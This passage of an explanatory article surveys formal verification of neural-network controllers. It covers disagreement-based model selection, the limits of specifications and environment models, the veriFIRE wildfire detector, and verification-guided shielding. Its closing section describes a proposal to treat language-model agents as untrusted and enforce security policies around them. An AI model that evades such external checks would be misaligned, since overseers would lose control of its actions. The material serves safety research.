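| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For Mountain Car, two more controllers survived under alternative removal rules, bringing the total to five, all of them good. The method also discarded many good networks, but this does little harm if the engineer needs only one.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Three controllers drawn at random from the Cartpole pool would all be good less than 2% of the time, so that result is hard to attribute to luck. For Mountain Car the figure is about 39%. The arithmetic pool was probably an easy case, because the researchers trained 50 networks and included only the five best and the five worst.

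Amir and colleagues also checked the hypothesis more directly by comparing thresholds among the networks the method had removed. Good pairs disagreed less than bad pairs in all five pools, by between 21% and 63%. For Cartpole, the average threshold was 4 for good pairs and 8.44 for bad ones. The averages were much closer in the pool of Aurora controllers trained in short episodes, at 20.67 for good pairs and 26.22 for bad ones. Even good controllers in that pool could differ a great deal on some inputs.

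The researchers then tried to replace the verifier with faster methods. Gradient attacks did fairly well on Aurora. The stronger of two attacks gave the same threshold as the verifier for 104 of the 120 pairs in the short-episode pool, and the 25% rule still selected only good controllers, but a rule that cuts the list at the largest gap between scores let a bad one through. On Cartpole and Mountain Car, the attacks let failing controllers through under every rule. The distance measure for those two tasks compares controllers only on inputs where both push in the same direction, and the attacks often had trouble meeting that condition.

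Random sampling with just 1,000 inputs kept only good networks for Cartpole, the arithmetic task and the long-episode Aurora pool, but it let some failing controllers through in the other two. The researchers also tried a common way of estimating uncertainty, which measures how much the outputs of a group of networks vary. They compared all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole controllers on 10,000 random inputs, and the group that varied least included a controller that failed in the new conditions. Verification was therefore the most reliable option, but in some of these tasks a method that needs much less computation would have led to an equally good choice.

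### When the wrong networks agree

The obvious worry is that networks may share a mistake. Suppose the correct output is the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the pool contains three networks:

- $A = \max(x_1, x_2)$
- $B = x_1$
- $C = x_1 + 0.1$

$A$ and $B$ differ most at $(0, 1)$, where $A$ gives 1 and $B$ gives 0, so their threshold is 1. $C$ gives 0.1 at the same input, so the threshold for $A$ and $C$ is 0.9. $B$ and $C$ always differ by 0.1. The disagreement scores are therefore 0.95 for $A$, 0.55 for $B$ and 0.5 for $C$, and the method removes $A$, the only correct network. $B$ and $C$ then have equal scores, so the method stops and returns both.

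This could easily happen if $x_1$ was never smaller than $x_2$ in training. $B$ would then have been right every time and $C$ off by only 0.1, so all three networks would have looked good. In the experiments, the networks in each pool shared an architecture and training procedure and differed only in the random seed. Changing the seed may change the accidental mistakes, but every network in the pool is still exposed to any misleading pattern in the training conditions. Also varying those conditions would probably make shared mistakes less likely.

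The verifier makes no error in this example. It proves a bound on how far two networks can differ over the whole set of inputs, and that bound holds whichever of them is right. The inference from agreement to correctness is a hypothesis that rests on the experiments, some of which support it well. Most controllers in the Cartpole pool and in one of the Aurora pools were failing ones, and the method still removed all of those, so they cannot have agreed with one another as closely as $B$ and $C$ do.

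Another Mountain Car experiment had less favourable results. Because 12 of the 16 controllers in that pool were good, the researchers assembled smaller pools in which good ones were rarer. With two good controllers and four bad ones, a random pick is good a third of the time. Filtering with the 25% rule raised this to 54%, and the other rules raised it to 63%, so a controller picked from the survivors would still be bad 37% to 46% of the time.

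Amir and colleagues state that the method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or will generalize. They also acknowledge that it assumes the task has a single solution. If some robots learned to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, both groups could succeed and still disagree sharply. The engineer must also know the range of possible inputs in advance, and for Aurora, translating levels of congestion into numbers takes networking expertise.

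Shared mistakes are easier to detect when the correct answers are known. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) studied groups of image classifiers whose outputs are averaged to reach a decision. Averaging helps little if the members all misclassify the same images. They started from images that every network classified correctly and used a verifier to look for small changes that would mislead two networks at once. The verifier found 49,978 such cases, while the best gradient attack found 27,703. Replacing the networks that most often shared mistakes made the groups more resistant to small changes in the images.

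## How far the guarantees reach, and their place in AI safety

What a verifier can prove about a controller depends on the size of the network, the specification and, for runs of many steps, the model of the environment. Faster verifiers can handle larger networks, but they don't correct a wrong specification or environment model.

### Network size

The industrial networks that Amir and colleagues described as beyond the reach of verification in 2021 had millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Going by its layer sizes, Aurora's network has 1,537, and the TurtleBot's has 483. Even at these sizes, one proof about Aurora took 4.5 hours, and many of the full-circle queries about the robot timed out. Both studies treat the verifier as a black box, so a better one could replace it without changes to the method. But in the robot study, Amir and colleagues say that their approach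 will scale only as verification technology does.

That technology has improved, but mostly for simple kinds of network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with functions like ReLU. The most capable robot controllers increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, or diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise in stages. Case splitting relies on the network being linear within each case, but a transformer contains functions that don't break up into linear pieces, and its input may be a history of any length. Researchers have begun trying to verify such networks, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists transformers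 as an open problem.

For the networks that verifiers can handle, the strength of the guarantee varies:

- Exact verifiers, such as the Marabou program that Amir's studies used, are sound and complete, so they can settle any query about a single decision given enough time.
- Bound-based verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, are also sound and usually faster, but they are complete only if they split the query into cases as well.
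- Probabilistic methods give a result that holds with a stated confidence. They scale better, but they can miss a violation.

A survey by Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on ReLU controllers for small tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Bound-based verifiers outperformed exact ones as the number of queries grew. The survey also compared programs that map all the inputs on which a controller breaks a requirement. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs. A probabilistic program called ε-ProVe covered 90.5% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

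These comparisons all concern single decisions. Researchers have no standard benchmark for runs of many steps, so it is hard to say how large a controller current tools can verify over such runs. Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main bottleneck there too.

### Writing the specification

People can only write requirements about quantities that the system represents. Corsi and colleagues faced this limit with a robot whose distance sensors are arranged like the TurtleBot's. An obstacle can stand between two beams without affecting any reading, so the robot can meet every requirement about its readings and still hit something. The researchers say their requirements may not cover all collisions.

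If a robot can meet a requirement by standing still, it also needs a competing goal. For a robot that must keep returning to its charging station, Manganaris and colleagues suggest adding a reward for useful work, such as collecting objects. Verification could then establish that the robot keeps returning, but how well it works would still depend on training and need separate tests.

Another approach is to have a program infer the specification from recordings of good behaviour. So far this works only for narrow classes of requirement, because the number of possible formulas is enormous and the recordings rule out few of them. Even when the program finds a plausible formula, someone still has to decide whether it expresses what people want.

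### Modelling the environment

If the transition relation in a multi-step proof omits something that can happen, the verifier may return UNSAT for a system that fails in use.

Suppose a robot drives forward whenever the nearest obstacle is more than 20 centimetres away, and collides if the distance falls below 15. If every step is exactly 5 centimetres long, a verifier can prove that the robot never collides. But on a wet floor the robot might slide 7 centimetres, and a step that starts 21 centimetres from the obstacle would then end at 14. The proof is still correct, but it assumes 5-centimetre steps, so it doesn't cover the wet floor.

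An engineer could widen the model to allow any step of up to 8 centimetres, which would cover the wet floor. But the verifier might then return counterexamples that never occur on the floors where the robot works, as it might with a precondition that is too wide.

Amir's studies mostly avoid this problem by choosing cases with simple transitions. When the TurtleBot turns, its readings shift by one place, but only if nothing else in the room moves. Amir and colleagues left moving objects and additional robots to future work.

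Marzari and colleagues find that most methods assume the system's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, whereas real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. Researchers can train a certificate, such as a barrier function, on recorded runs without an explicit model. But Manganaris and colleagues point out that training alone does not guarantee that the certificate meets its conditions in every state. The spacecraft study used a verifier to provide that guarantee, which again required the equations of motion.

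### An industrial test on wildfire images

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems, ran into all three difficulties on an industrial system. Its networks examine infrared images taken from an aircraft but do not steer it. One network picks out suspicious patches. A second receives two successive images of a patch, each 25 pixels square, and outputs a confidence score for whether a fire has just appeared.

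In June 2026, Refaeli and colleagues reported on verifying the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. They took real recordings without fires and planted an artificial fire signal in the later image. If $b$ is the background, $t$ the fire signal and $f$ the network's confidence, their first requirement was

$$f(b + \alpha t) \ge f(b + t) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 1 and 2.}$$

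The requirement is that making the fire up to twice as intense must not reduce the confidence below its original value. This is weaker than requiring the confidence to rise steadily, because the confidence may rise and then partly fall. The verifier settled all 2,011 queries, each within five minutes. It proved the requirement for 1,134 backgrounds (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877.

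The second requirement concerned blur. A distant fire is almost a point, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a 5-by-5-pixel square. The pattern depends on where the fire falls within the central pixel and on small manufacturing differences between sensors. The network's confidence had to stay above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of horizontal position, vertical position, blur width and intensity.

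| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire does not lower confidence | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Blur does not hide the fire | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

62% of the blur queries reached the four-hour limit. The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698, but the outcomes add up to 2,011. On average, proofs took 2.2 hours and counterexamples took 43.5 seconds.

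The detector was the same in both experiments, so its size can't explain the difference. The first requirement varied only one number, while the second varied four and needed an additional network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate the manufacturer's formula for the blur, which was too complicated for the verifier. The imitation's errors stayed below the sensor's noise on the training and validation data, but the researchers had not proved that this holds for every input. Strictly speaking, the 548 proofs therefore apply to the imitation rather than to the formula. Each proof also covers only one background, so none shows how the detector would perform over unfamiliar terrain.

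When verification fails, the researchers trace the counterexamples to particular background textures or fire signals and use them to choose new training data. They see scale as the main obstacle to making verification a standard part of development, because real industrial networks are often larger than theirs.

### Shielding only where proof is missing

Unlike a counterexample, which only shows that a controller can fail, a shield supplies a better action, but it has to check every action while the system runs. Corsi and colleagues measured the added computing time in Particle World, a simulation in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They trained more than 250 controllers and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs on which each of them would. A shield prevented the collisions and changed only 5% to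 11% of the actions, but it multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

Their solution, verification-guided shielding, switches the shield off wherever a proof makes it unnecessary. It has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into regions and tests sample points in each. If it finds no violation in a region, it marks the region as probably safe. Otherwise it either splits the region further or marks it as unsafe.
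2. Marabou checks the regions marked as probably safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones, because checking a long list at every step would itself be slow. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average. Merging may sweep in some safe inputs, which costs time but does not weaken the guarantee.
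4. A solver turns the unsafe regions into a logical formula and tries to shorten it.
5. Once the controller is running, the system checks whether each input falls in an unsafe region. If it does, the shield examines the controller's action and replaces it if necessary. If it doesn't, the action goes ahead unchecked.

The researchers tested the method on five controllers for Particle World and five for a simulated robot without a map. The table gives the range for each group. Computing time is relative to the same controller without a shield.

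| | Particle World | Robot without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time, verification-guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Steps on which the guided shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Reduction in computing time | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The largest savings come with a weaker guarantee. To save time, the researchers skipped step 2 for the robot, so the regions where its shield stays off are only probably safe. They also left step 4 out of both tests because it made the system slightly slower.

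In Particle World, where the proofs are complete, the method still requires a lot of computation. The guided shield ran on three to eight times as many steps as the permanent shield had needed to correct, so a more precise map of the unsafe inputs could further reduce how often it runs. Step 2, which prepares the map, took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per controller on a cluster with 160 processors, for networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It runs only once, before the controller goes into use.

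The method also inherits the limits of its parts. Someone has to express the requirements in logic and know how the agent's actions change its situation. When the shield steps in, it picks an action that meets the requirements but may not be the best one for the task.

Engineers could also repair the controller itself. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (November 2026) do this in independent work, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method starts from a failed check of a whole run, searches backwards for an earlier point where a different action would have avoided the danger, and changes the controller only in the affected regions. They repaired controllers on three benchmarks, but the method requires a controller that divides the possible states into cells and assigns one fixed action to each.

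### From the network to the rules around it

Amir and thirteen co-authors published the position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* in May 2026. It concerns AI agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. They argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it, so that guarantees do not depend on the model behaving well. They also call for research on translating ordinary-language instructions into formal security policies and verifying that the translation is correct. A separate component would then check the agent's actions against the policy. In the November 2026 version, they state that the paper does not address deceptive behaviour within models or existential risk.

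Most of Amir's controller work involves proving properties of the network, but here the proofs are about the rules around the network and the component that enforces them. Verification-guided shielding combines the two approaches, using proofs about the network to decide when the rules around it can be switched off. That would be hard to do for agents, since Corsi and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could verify a large language model. Enforcing rules from outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't require reasoning about the model's weights.

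Writing the specification becomes harder, though. "The obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres away" is a condition on one sensor reading, but whether information is sensitive depends on context. The authors acknowledge that any automatic check that a policy matches its instructions can only be probabilistic, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A system could therefore provably enforce its policy and still allow something the user meant to forbid.

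Amir appears to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on how soon more powerful systems will arrive. Others disagree about whether proof could make general-purpose AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can't model the physical world in enough detail, or measure its current state precisely enough, for such proofs to give strong guarantees against real threats.
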